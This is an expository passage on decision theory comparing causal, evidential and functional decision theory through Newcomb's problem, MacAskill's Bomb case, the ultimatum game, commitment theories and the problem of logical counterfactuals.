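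Another commenter says that the comparison is unfair because the options change with the agent's theory. An FDT son risks his existence by choosing to stay childless, whereas a CDT son with an FDT father risks nothing. Giving the CDT son a CDT father removes this difference, but half of such sons would then never exist. These CDT sons would average 50 if the missing sons are counted as zeros, and 100 if only people who exist are counted. FDT sons average 60, which is better than the first figure and worse than the second.

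Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a somewhat better test is which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. For example, someone already facing a blackmailer does better by paying. Selfish CDT agents generally win by this test, though Schwarz admits he can't prove it is the right one.

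### Scoring a whole population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes defining the performance of a theory *d* as E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if a policy-maker got everyone to follow *d*, perhaps through education.

Sjölander also introduces "personal decision theory", under which an agent chooses the act it believes would be best in its own case. He defines CDT as choosing the act that would be best on average if everyone in the population performed it. Suppose smoking would make 60% of people happy and 40% unhappy, and abstaining would have the opposite effect on each person. If everyone followed his version of CDT, they would all smoke and 60% would be happy. They would all be happy if they instead followed personal decision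 theory and each knew which act would make them happy.

He proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory, and that CDT scores at least as well as any theory, such as EDT, that has everyone perform the same act. The proofs assume that the beliefs agents base their choices on are correct, and that a decision theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose.

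The first assumption is demanding. Followers of personal decision theory must know exactly what each act would bring them, so it is not surprising that they do best. Sjölander's CDT is also narrower than the theory most causal decision theorists defend, since Lewis's formula lets an agent use everything she believes about her own situation. Sjölander suspects that some earlier authors already had the personal version in mind.

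Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption. A predictor who studies eye movements or brain activity may pick up signs of the agent's decision theory, so the theory affects the prediction as well as the act. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one, and let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT agents take both boxes and, if the predictor is accurate enough, EDT agents take one. CDT then scores higher only if:

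Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the cutoff is 0.001. If the predictor uses only facts such as age and education, which would stay the same if people changed theories, Δ is 0 and a CDT population averages $1,000 more per person than an EDT population. If she is 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and an EDT population averages $979,000 more per person.

A rule that sometimes takes both boxes at random can earn even more. Suppose that when someone takes both boxes with probability *p*, the predictor predicts two-boxing with probability *p*². The best *p* is then 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box.

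Sjölander does not give LDT a score, but his cutoff is close to the one an LDT agent would use. LDT recommends taking one box if changing the algorithm's output would change the prediction enough to outweigh the small prize, and taking both if the predictor relies only on age and education. EDT would still recommend taking one box in the second case if those facts predicted people's choices well enough. This suggests that an LDT population could match the better of the two scores. But a policy-maker who follows CDT could use the same measure, because setting people's decision theory causally affects what the predictor finds. Sjölander also assumes that people act independently, so his theorems don't cover the tournament.

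### Three meanings of "does better"

Asking which option does better can mean asking which act does better in a given situation. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, given what is already in them, and defecting earns an extra point in every match, given the other players' moves. CDT is designed to compare acts in this way, and the fact that one-boxers end up richer does not show that it ranks them wrongly.

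The question can also be about policies, whose effects include how others respond to them. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, one-boxing is the better policy. In the tournament, the best policy depends on who adopts it. An LDT newcomer does best by cooperating, because the other LDT players' choices match its own, while a CDT newcomer does best by defecting.

One can also ask which rule would be best if everybody followed it. In a group of 100 LDT players, each would earn 198 points, compared with 99 each in a group of 100 CDT players, even though a lone CDT player among LDT players earns more than they do. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how much the prediction would change if everyone changed their decision theory.

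Causal decision theorists accept that a disposition to one-box can be worth having. To show that they are still wrong to take both boxes, their critics must explain why an agent should follow the best policy when a different act would now leave her better off.

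## Should a policy be followed after it has turned out badly?

An LDT agent sometimes gives up money because a policy of giving it up looked best beforehand. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who would give up his life for the same reason.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill calls the case Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of him to learn which box he would take, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected him to take Right. She made one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left him a note saying that she expected him to take Right, so the bomb is in Left. He is the last person in the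 universe, he has a happy life, and he knows that nobody will ever predict his choices again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left. He doesn't update on the sight of the bomb, but asks what would follow from each output his algorithm could give on seeing one. If the output is "Right", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and he has to pay. If the output is "Left", she almost certainly foresaw that too, and the box is empty. Let *D* be the value in dollars that he puts on not burning to death. His expected losses are:

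Right: about $100

Left: D / 10²⁴

Heighn, a forum user who defends FDT, points out in *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1* that Left is better unless the agent values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If the agent values it at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs him on average far less than a trillionth of a cent.

MacAskill objects that this breaks a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act that brings the most utility. Some people reply that nobody should be completely certain of a fact about the world, but MacAskill thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well. He finds taking Left more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

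One commenter on his essay thinks the bomb distorts people's judgement. Whatever their decision theory, most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried the same tiny chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Suppose also that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. A policy of taking Left then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right whenever the fine is in Left costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine takes Left and loses $1,000, when taking Right would have cost him $100. This sounds less mad than burning to death, but it still breaks Guaranteed Payoffs.

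### A bet that has already lost

Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill that the policy of taking Left almost never goes wrong. He compared the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, since losing doesn't show that the bet was foolish. Another commenter, who edited Soares and Levinstein's paper, said MacAskill's objection is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

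Both comparisons defend a decision that somebody made before knowing the outcome. The gambler and the passenger can do nothing once they learn the outcome, but the agent in Bomb can still take Right and live.

The commenter who mentioned the plane also describes a bet that is more like Bomb, because the loser can back out. A good predictor offers an agent $2 if he calls a fair coin correctly, and he owes her $1 if he doesn't. She pays only if she expects that he would have paid after losing. A policy of paying therefore earns an average of 50 cents, and a policy of backing out earns nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, he should keep his dollar if he loses, so an agent she expects to follow that principle can't profit from the offer.

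This is a real drawback of the principle. A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent should have bound himself before the toss to pay, if he could, and that if he didn't, he now has no reason to hand over a dollar, because he will never receive the money he would have won on heads.

MacAskill also objects to judging a choice by what the agent believed earlier. In his example, somebody who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but prefers hummus after tasting both, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent would choose hummus too, because the best policy was always to eat whichever he turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the predictor's behaviour depends on how the agent would respond to what he sees.

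Demski's defence requires a starting point from which to judge policies. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that MacAskill's description supplies one by stating how often the predictor errs. If MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 fee, with no predictor, an FDT agent would pay the fee. But this doesn't explain why someone who knows that the rare error has occurred should still care about the odds against it. The commenter with the coin bet supports FDT but concedes that the case for this step has not been as compelling as it should be.

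### The driver and the bomb

Stuart Armstrong and several other commenters point out that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The traveller is already safe in the city and knows that paying will only leave her $1,000 poorer. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle, at least as MacAskill states it.

One can reject the principle and still take Right. The traveller is alive because the driver correctly judged that she would pay. The agent who takes Left has gained nothing from being disposed to do so, because the predictor misjudged him. One could therefore hold that an agent should follow a policy that has already benefited them but abandon one that has failed.

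A defender of FDT will answer that this exception costs the agent money. Suppose his policy is to take Left unless he sees a bomb there. If the predictor foresees how he would respond to a bomb, she expects him to take Right, so she puts the bomb in Left and he pays $100. Only someone who would take Left even with the bomb in it can expect to find Left empty. That is a good reason to want such a policy before the prediction, but not obviously a reason to follow it after seeing the bomb.

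### If the agent might be the simulation

Armstrong also argues that the agent may not be in front of a real bomb. If the predictor's simulation sees the same bomb and note, the agent can't tell whether he is the simulation. If he is, choosing Left will cause the predictor to leave the real box empty.

Wei Dai points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If he sees an empty Left box, he will take Left, as anyone would. A real agent who then sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake and never predicted how he would respond to a bomb. An LDT agent would take Right in that case. Bomb is a problem for LDT only if the predictor predicted how the agent would respond to the bomb.

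Suppose the simulation does see a bomb, so the agent can't tell whether he is the simulation or the real person. Neal used the same uncertainty to argue that even a CDT agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, where a 50% chance of being the simulation was enough. In Bomb, the agent must be much surer that he is the simulation. If he cares about the real person's money and values his life at $10 million, taking Left gains $100 if he is the simulation and loses nearly $10 million if he is real. Under CDT, he should therefore take Left only if his chance of being real is below about 1 in 100,000.

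A CDT agent's chance of being the simulation depends on what he expects to do. If he is sure he would take Left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so he is almost certainly the simulation and Left looks better. If he is sure he would take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, so his chance of being real is about half and Right looks better. The simulation argument therefore gives him a reason to take Left only if he already expects to take it.

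As in Newcomb's problem, the argument fails for an agent who cares only about his own future, and Dai concedes that such a person could sensibly take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Dai regards this as a problem for applying the theory to people, who plausibly have such preferences. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes. Dai agrees, but notes that the person in the story has not bound himself.

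Suppose the agent knows that he and the bomb are real. The predictor could have worked out his response by reasoning about him without simulating anyone, much as FairBot proves things about a program without running it. This would answer a defender who says that a simulation without the agent's knowledge would be a poor guide to what he will do. Armstrong accepts that if there was no simulation and the agent knows that she predicted Right, he should take Right. FDT does not recommend Right if her prediction depended on the same computation as his choice.

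Heighn defends FDT's answer by arguing that the agent decides twice, first in the predictor's head and then in front of the boxes. He says that Guaranteed Payoffs, if it applies at all, applies to the first decision, where choosing Left virtually guarantees a free box. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is good advice about what kind of agent to be, but that an agent who already exists has no reason to harm himself when he is sure to get nothing for it. Heighn's argument doesn't remove the difficulty, because the real agent still has to choose and already knows what the predictor concluded.

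### Turning down the dollar

Suppose an LDT Responder cares only about money and rejects any offer below $5. A Proposer who predicts Responders correctly 99% of the time offers $5 to Responders he expects to reject anything lower, and $1 to the rest. Her policy earns 0.99 × $5 = $4.95 on average, while accepting every offer would earn 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $5 = $1.04. If he misjudges her and offers $1, she still rejects it and gives up a guaranteed dollar.

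This case has the same structure as Bomb, with the low offer in place of the bomb. In both, the agent's policy was supposed to prevent what has just happened. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the Responder should take the dollar. A Responder who uses Yudkowsky's curve also breaks this principle, though she turns down $1 only about 45% of the time. Failed threats are similar. One commenter on MacAskill's essay gives the example of nuclear deterrence, in which a country that would never retaliate invites attack, although retaliating after an attack may gain it nothing.

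Many people would reject $1 in the ultimatum game and also take Right in Bomb, and most of them are not inconsistent. Some reject the $1 to punish the Proposer, and others do so to keep offers high for other Responders. Neither reason applies in Bomb, where there is nobody else to punish or help.

A Responder who rejects $1 purely because of her policy has a harder time justifying Right. She can't appeal to the certainty of the bomb, because the dollar was equally certain, or to death mattering more than a dollar, because her calculation already takes this into account. Her best justification is doubt about the predictor. Suppose that before seeing the boxes she thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor was a fraud who placed the bomb by tossing a coin. A policy of taking Left would then carry a 1 in 2,000 chance of death, an average loss of $5,000 if she values her life at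 $10 million. An LDT agent would pay the $100 to avoid that. At that valuation, even a 1 in 50,000 chance of fraud would make the two policies about equally good.

So LDT would rarely, if ever, tell a real person to take the box with the bomb, although it might often tell her to turn down a low offer. But if she is as sure of the predictor as MacAskill stipulates, she can't accept the LDT argument for turning down the dollar but reject the same argument in Bomb.

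### Gauthier's test

Several philosophers have looked for a rule that lets people keep useful commitments without following every policy to the end. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar will pay you $1 million at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at judging intentions, and he will have either paid you or not before it is time to drink.

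Kavka thought drinking the toxin would be irrational. If you know this, you can't sincerely intend to drink it, so you don't get the million. Gauthier thinks drinking is rational. He points out that it would be worth spending an uncomfortable night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that convinced the scholar. Deciding to drink it gets you the same money without the bad night. According to Gauthier, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, including the benefits of being able to give sincere assurances.

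He adds that keeping a commitment is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. In MacIntosh's (2022) summary of this rule, it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave your life worse than if you had never had the intention.

By this test, you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. The traveller should pay the driver, because if she had never intended to pay, she would have died in the desert. But the agent in Bomb should take Right, because if he had never intended to take Left, he would have lost only $100. And a selfish Responder should accept a $1 offer, because carrying out her intention to reject it would leave her with nothing.

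Gauthier's test distinguishes policies that have turned out well from policies that have turned out badly, but it puts a Responder who follows it at a disadvantage. She can't sincerely threaten to reject $1, so a selfish Proposer who can predict her will offer exactly that. Gauthier acknowledged that threats may not seem to fit his account well.

### Plans, binding and commitment

Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of *resolute choice*, as it is usually described, has no such limit. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even when abandoning it would bring more, and he regards doing so as rational. If he had resolved to take Left whatever he saw, he would take Left in Bomb, but if he had never made a plan for anything like Bomb, he could take Right.

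Plans can matter even when nobody predicts the agent's choices. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. She gains utility equal to the size of each piece she eats, up to 1 for the whole apple. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10. Accepting any single piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many, so a CDT or EDT agent accepts each one and ends up with −9. An agent who resolved to stop after 100 pieces would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

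Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the case, conclude that Eve's only problem is that she can't bind herself, and deny that her loss counts against standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence. He also shows that it wouldn't protect CDT in every case, because a CDT agent who could bind himself would still take both boxes if Newcomb's predictor had made her prediction before he was born.

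Meacham considers a different rule, under which an agent does whatever he would have bound himself to do at the beginning, given his initial beliefs. Schwarz places this rule in the same family as FDT. Under it, Left is the rational act in Bomb, unless the agent's initial beliefs already included the bomb, in which case he would have bound himself to take Right. Unlike McClennen's rule, this one applies even to someone who never made a plan.

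In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) proposes keeping FDT's recommendations but no longer calling them a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can be beneficial, so Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment pays Parfit's driver and takes Left in Bomb. She can admit that taking Left is irrational and still do it out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether a person could actually do this.

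This explains why someone might take Left without claiming that burning to death is in her interest. But a CDT agent has a reason to make the commitment only for predictions she can still influence. That is why the agent who rewrote itself on Monday had no reason to cooperate with Sunday's predictor. If the predictor in Bomb studied her before she made the commitment, extending the commitment to that prediction could only hurt her. Schmied answers that hardly anybody has faced predictors accurate enough for this to matter. Schmied also doubts that the proposal can avoid deeper questions about what an agent's choice affects, and thinks FDT's supporters are closer to the truth.

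MacAskill likewise separates the act from the policy, but he says the agent should take Right. He suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, dispositions and rules separately, so a disposition to take Left could be the best to have even though taking Left is wrong. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate.

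The table shows how each position applies to an agent who cares only about their own payoff. The $1 offer comes from a Proposer who misjudged the Responder.

| Position | Pays Parfit's driver? | Box in Bomb | Reply to the $1 offer | Is the choice in Bomb rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, applied to acts only | No | Right | Accepts | Yes |
| MacAskill's version of CDT | No, though the disposition to pay may be best | Right | Accepts | Yes |
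| Gauthier | Yes | Right | Accepts | Yes |
| McClennen | If she planned to | Left, if he planned to | Rejects, if she planned to | Yes |
| Meacham's binding rule | Yes | Left | Rejects | Yes |
| FDT | Yes | Left | Rejects | Yes |
| Schmied's commitment proposal | Yes | Left | Rejects | No, but the commitment requires it |

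## Is there a fact about what a different output would change?

When an LDT Responder rejects $1, she relies on a claim about what the Proposer would have done if her algorithm had returned "accept". This is a logical counterfactual, and critics doubt that such claims are ever true or false. An algorithm's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 6288 and 1048. If hers returns "reject", it could not have returned "accept", whatever else had happened. Under FDT, she supposes that it returned "accept" and works out what else would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the method as an open problem.

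### What follows from a false sum

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. It is also 7336, so:

1. 7336 = 3159.
2. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0.
3. Dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0.
4. Multiplying by 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000 = 0.

An algorithm's outputs can be numbered 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. If an agent's algorithm provably returns 1, and the agent supposes that it returns 2, the agent can derive 1 = 2. Anything follows from that contradiction, including any payoff at all. The agent could conclude that an opaque box with a million dollars in it is empty, or that an empty one holds a million.

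Schwarz points out that mathematicians prove there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty and also put a million dollars in it, because anything follows from a contradiction.

A program that chooses by searching for proofs can take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it first looks for a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," and takes the $5 if it finds one. Such a proof exists, even though the second half of the sentence looks false. If the program found a proof, it would not take the $10, and the second half would then be true because ordinary logic treats any "if" statement with a false premise as true. So the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, which is also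 why two FairBots cooperate, the sentence is therefore provable, and the program takes the $5.

One could try to imagine that a false sum is true without deducing anything from it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would be nothing like ours, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics. He imagines a world without atoms or electrons, where nothing has any value.

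Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) want to change one output and hold nearly everything else fixed. Schwarz asks how much they can hold fixed. If an agent supposes that her algorithm takes one box in Newcomb's problem, can she hold fixed what it does in the hitchhiker case? If she can't, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

He also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem about consistent preferences covers FDT. The theorem requires coherent probabilities, but an agent who supposes a false output while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic denies something those axioms imply. The theorem also requires that when an agent supposes an act, she supposes that she performs it. In the blackmail case, if the victim's algorithm returns "refuse", she never performs the act of refusing, because the letter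 never comes.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act." Some possible agents do choose the act, so the supposition involves no mathematical falsehood. But it doesn't determine what else to change, so the agent still needs a rule for deciding whether a different kind of agent would have faced a different prediction.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

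Even if an agent could suppose a different output, she would need to know where else her algorithm is running. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about this either. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't, so it gives −4 for 2 + 2. It could be adding the numbers and reversing the sign, or it could just be adding, if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign. He thinks this depends on how we interpret the display, so there is no fact about whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. He says the same of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her.

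*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to FDT's critics, argues that the agent doesn't need to settle this. It counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. If *f* and *g* are the two processes and φ is the relabelling, the condition is:

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

For the calculators, φ keeps the inputs the same and flips the sign of the output. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whatever the minus sign means. This seems a good answer to the calculator example, because a predictor's choice of notation doesn't affect whether she fills the box.

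MacAskill also objects that, on most accounts of computation, one physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match an agent's algorithm under some interpretation, the agent would have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice. The reply is that she should consider only matches that she can find, test and use. One could always pair states of the economy with steps in her reasoning after the fact, but the pairing wouldn't help her predict the economy. A reader of a later essay against FDT suggests using the philosopher David Chalmers's stricter account of computation, which might rule out such accidental matches.

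### A predictor whose model only resembles you

Most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithms. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that a predictor predicts from nationality alone. Another predictor might paint a box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle not to pick it. FDT would apparently treat the links in both cases as mere correlations and recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked.

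*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts this consequence and holds that the agent should take both boxes if the predictor doesn't simulate the agent's decision process. This is consistent, but it means that FDT, like CDT, recommends two-boxing with predictors like Neal's, who sort people into categories. Many one-boxers would want to get the million from such predictors too.

Demski suggests that nationality might still involve a weak link. Suppose a Scottish agent two-boxes because of a fairy tale that she and 10% of Scots read as children. If she had reasoned differently, perhaps the other readers would have too. That would change a prediction based on the majority if 55% of Scots two-box, since the figure would fall to 45%, but not if 70% do, since it would fall only to 60%.

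Now suppose that the predictor does model the agent's reasoning, but not exactly. Would her model have returned something else if the agent's algorithm had? One suggestion, raised in *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate*, is to treat this as uncertainty about whether the two are equivalent. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the model returns whatever her algorithm returns. Otherwise the prediction doesn't depend on her, and the box is full with probability *q*. The two options then score as follows:

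One-box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000

Two-box: (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better whenever *p* is above 0.001, whatever *q* is. So the agent can be very unsure that the link exists and still take one box. A critic will answer that if there is no fact about the link, *p* is not the probability of anything.

Treating the link as uncertain also helps answer MacAskill's objection that FDT has implausible discontinuities. He imagines a case where something like the smoking lesion affects both the agent's choice and the money in the box, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then makes the process gradually more complex until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change makes FDT switch to one box. But if the probability *p* of a link rises gradually, so does the value of one-boxing. When *p* is 0.0011, one-boxing is better by only $100.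 As Demski notes, any theory that compares expected values will switch its advice where the values of two options cross. This reply doesn't work if two processes either share a computation or don't, with nothing in between.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice can switch more than once. An agent clever enough to detect when it is being simulated would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality.

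### Equal accuracy, different methods

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which argues that FDT has no definite content and adds a sharper objection about methods of prediction. Suppose a gene predicts two-boxing with 99.9% accuracy, and the second box always holds $1,000. One predictor tests the agent's DNA and puts $3,000 in the first box if she lacks the gene. Another simulates her and puts $3,000 in that box if the simulation takes one box. The simulation is also 99.9% accurate and is wrong about exactly the same people as the gene test, so the two predictors always agree.

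FDT seems to recommend two boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that an agent's choice shouldn't depend on which of two methods a predictor uses if they always give the same predictions. To support this, the essay imagines that both predictors send a signal and that whichever arrives first determines the money. Since the signals always agree, it can't matter which one wins the race. CDT recommends two boxes in both cases and EDT recommends one, so neither has this problem. (*Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* had earlier used a similar gene test to ask what is wrong with EDT.)

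One commenter replied that FDT recommends two boxes in *both* cases. If a woman has the gene but takes one box, the gene test mispredicts her choice, and by stipulation the simulation does too. The simulation's prediction matches her gene even when her reasoning leads her to choose differently, so changing the output of her reasoning wouldn't change the prediction.

Alternatively, the two methods might have agreed about everyone so far but would disagree about a carrier of the gene who worked out that she should take one box. In that case they aren't equivalent, and FDT can treat them differently. FDT avoids the contradiction either way, but an agent who knows only that the predictor is right 99.9% of the time can't tell what FDT recommends.

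### Statistical or undefined

The essay's central argument is a dilemma about what it means for something to depend on an algorithm's output. One possibility is that the dependence is statistical. The agent considers what she knew before making any observations, and asks how much she would expect to get if she learned that her algorithm returned "one-box", and how much if she learned that it returned "two-box". Both questions are well defined because they use ordinary conditional probabilities. But the resulting theory is *updateless EDT*, which picks the policy that would have been the best news before she observed anything.

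An agent who follows updateless EDT takes one box even when the predictor only reads a gene, because one-boxing is evidence that she lacks the gene. According to Bentham's Bulldog, she also refuses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT's proponents criticize EDT for that refusal, so they can't easily accept it.

They could amend the theory so that she considers only what her output indicates about other *algorithms*, which would exclude the lesion. The essay answers with a new version of the case, in which the lesion itself is harmless, but a separate algorithm checks for it, damages the health of anyone who has it and makes them more likely to smoke. Abstaining is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so under the amended theory she should abstain, even though abstaining still has no effect on her health.

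If the dependence isn't statistical, FDT needs some other measure of how much one algorithm's output would change with another's. That measure can't be how often the outputs agree, or rest on irrelevant similarities, such as whether two people make the same jokes. Bentham's Bulldog sees no plausible candidate and concludes that FDT gives almost no advice, except perhaps where two algorithms' outputs match perfectly.

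A commenter answered that an agent can sometimes *prove* that the outputs match. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. They are the same program written in two languages, which differ only in that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The program in the red room reasons as follows:

1. Suppose my algorithm returns "cooperate" here.
2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, I get another valid computation, so the algorithm also returns "cooperate" in the blue room.
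3. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so my twin cooperates too.

The same steps show that if the program defects, so does its twin, and the program therefore cooperates. This reasoning assumes only that the algorithm treats the two colours alike, and it uses no statistics. It is useful only while the program doesn't yet know its own output. If the program knew that it would cooperate, it could derive anything from supposing that it defects.

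This is a good reply for copies and faithful simulations, but the essay had already allowed a possible exception for perfect matches. Most real cases are more like that of a brother who thinks somewhat as you do, and the reply doesn't cover those.

### Are causal suppositions any better off?

Several commenters objected that the same complaint applies to CDT. Pearl's method uses a graph to work out what an intervention would do, but the arrows in the graph are supposed to represent what interventions would do. One commenter called these definitions "ultimately fairly circular". Lewis's account of counterfactuals has a similar gap. On his account, what would happen if the agent took one box is what happens in the closest possible world in which it does, but it isn't obvious what makes one world the closest.

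Schwarz thinks CDT avoids this problem, an important difference that the essay also stresses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same, but Schwarz replies that it need not. When a two-boxer considers taking one box, he can imagine that his decision function returned "one-box" and that the prediction was the same. This might be unlikely, but it isn't mathematically impossible. Demski once argued that CDT must face the problem too, because physics is itself mathematics. He withdrew the argument after someone pointed out that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed.

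Another commenter gave an example in which people do seem to reason sensibly about mathematical impossibilities. Some tests for prime numbers use randomly chosen checks. In a standard test, a number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so it passes ten with a probability below one in a million. Someone whose number passes all ten concludes that it is almost certainly prime, because otherwise it would probably have failed. If the number is prime, she has learned something by considering an impossibility. However, her probabilities come from the random choice of checks, and an FDT agent has no such source for the probability that a different output would have changed a prediction.

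Many causal claims also have the advantage of being testable. To find out whether a sprinkler wets the pavement, one can switch it on at random times. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends randomised trials for predictors too, to check whether they follow people's decisions or a superficial correlation. One could, for example, teach a random group to take one box and see whether the predictions change. But this tests whether changing people's reasoning before the prediction affects it, and a CDT agent already accepts that it can. The trial can't show that he should reason as if he were changing a prediction that has already been made.

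The commenters are right that causal suppositions lack a complete foundation, but CDT's gap is smaller than FDT's. Proponents of both theories need a way to choose among possible worlds, and FDT's proponents also need a way to suppose something impossible without every conclusion following from it.

### Attempts at a definition

Demski thinks work on *logical induction* partly answers the worry about coherence. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and it doesn't require certainty about everything that known facts imply. But he concedes that this work has so far produced only a kind of conditional probability, which is closer to EDT than to what FDT needs. An exact theory also exists for programs of the FairBot type. In that theory, what counts as possible depends on what the agent can prove.

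*Operationalizing FDT* considers three ways to define the links between facts. On the third, two facts are linked if their shortest proofs share structure. The displays of two calculators that add the same numbers would be linked because one calculation explains both. People are usually confident of facts without having proofs, so the paper would extend the idea to less formal arguments. The definition would work even for an agent who already knew all the facts, so she wouldn't have to pretend not to know her own output. But the paper leaves open whether the resulting graphs would match intuition. A commenter also asked how the proposal would handle cases in which one fact counts against another.

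The reply of July 2026 avoids logical counterfactuals by giving the agent a procedure it calls *pragmatic FDT*. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own reasoning up to relabelling. For each match, it finds the rule that would do best if adopting that rule also determined what the other process does, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. The agent follows the rule if it does better than CDT's choice, and otherwise follows CDT.

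To find matches, the agent can compare the code of two processes or feed both many inputs and check whether their outputs ever differ. The processes need to match only in what matters for the decision. For example, two thermostats can switch on the heating under the same conditions but differ in every other way. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes if the predictor reads a gene and the agent finds no match, but takes one box if it knows the predictor is running a faithful simulation.

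This gives definite advice in more cases than the original theory. But the procedure assumes that adopting a rule fixes the matching process, an assumption two-boxers reject. The author also admits that the procedure fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option. Two agents in the same situation may get different advice because one is better at finding matches, which is reasonable for a practical method but awkward for someone who thinks there is a single fact about what depends on an agent's algorithm.

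### What this means for a $1 offer

Much of the analysis of the ultimatum game doesn't need logical counterfactuals. The Proposer only has to estimate how likely the Responder is to reject each offer. His best offer therefore doesn't depend on which decision theory is right, whether he faces Calvillo and Burgeno's students, a Responder who uses Yudkowsky's curve or a population with some soft Responders. The causal reason for committing in advance to reject low offers doesn't need logical counterfactuals either.

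The disputed conclusion is that a selfish Responder who has already seen a $1 offer should reject it. Suppose that two Proposers each predict Responders with 99% accuracy, offering $5 to those they expect to reject anything less and $1 to everyone else. One simulates the Responder. The other looks up her home town, because people from some towns nearly always reject low offers and people from others nearly always accept them. Each has offered her $1, and she has to reply:

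| Theory | Proposer simulates her | Proposer looks up her home town |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Accepts | Accepts |
| EDT | Accepts | Accepts |
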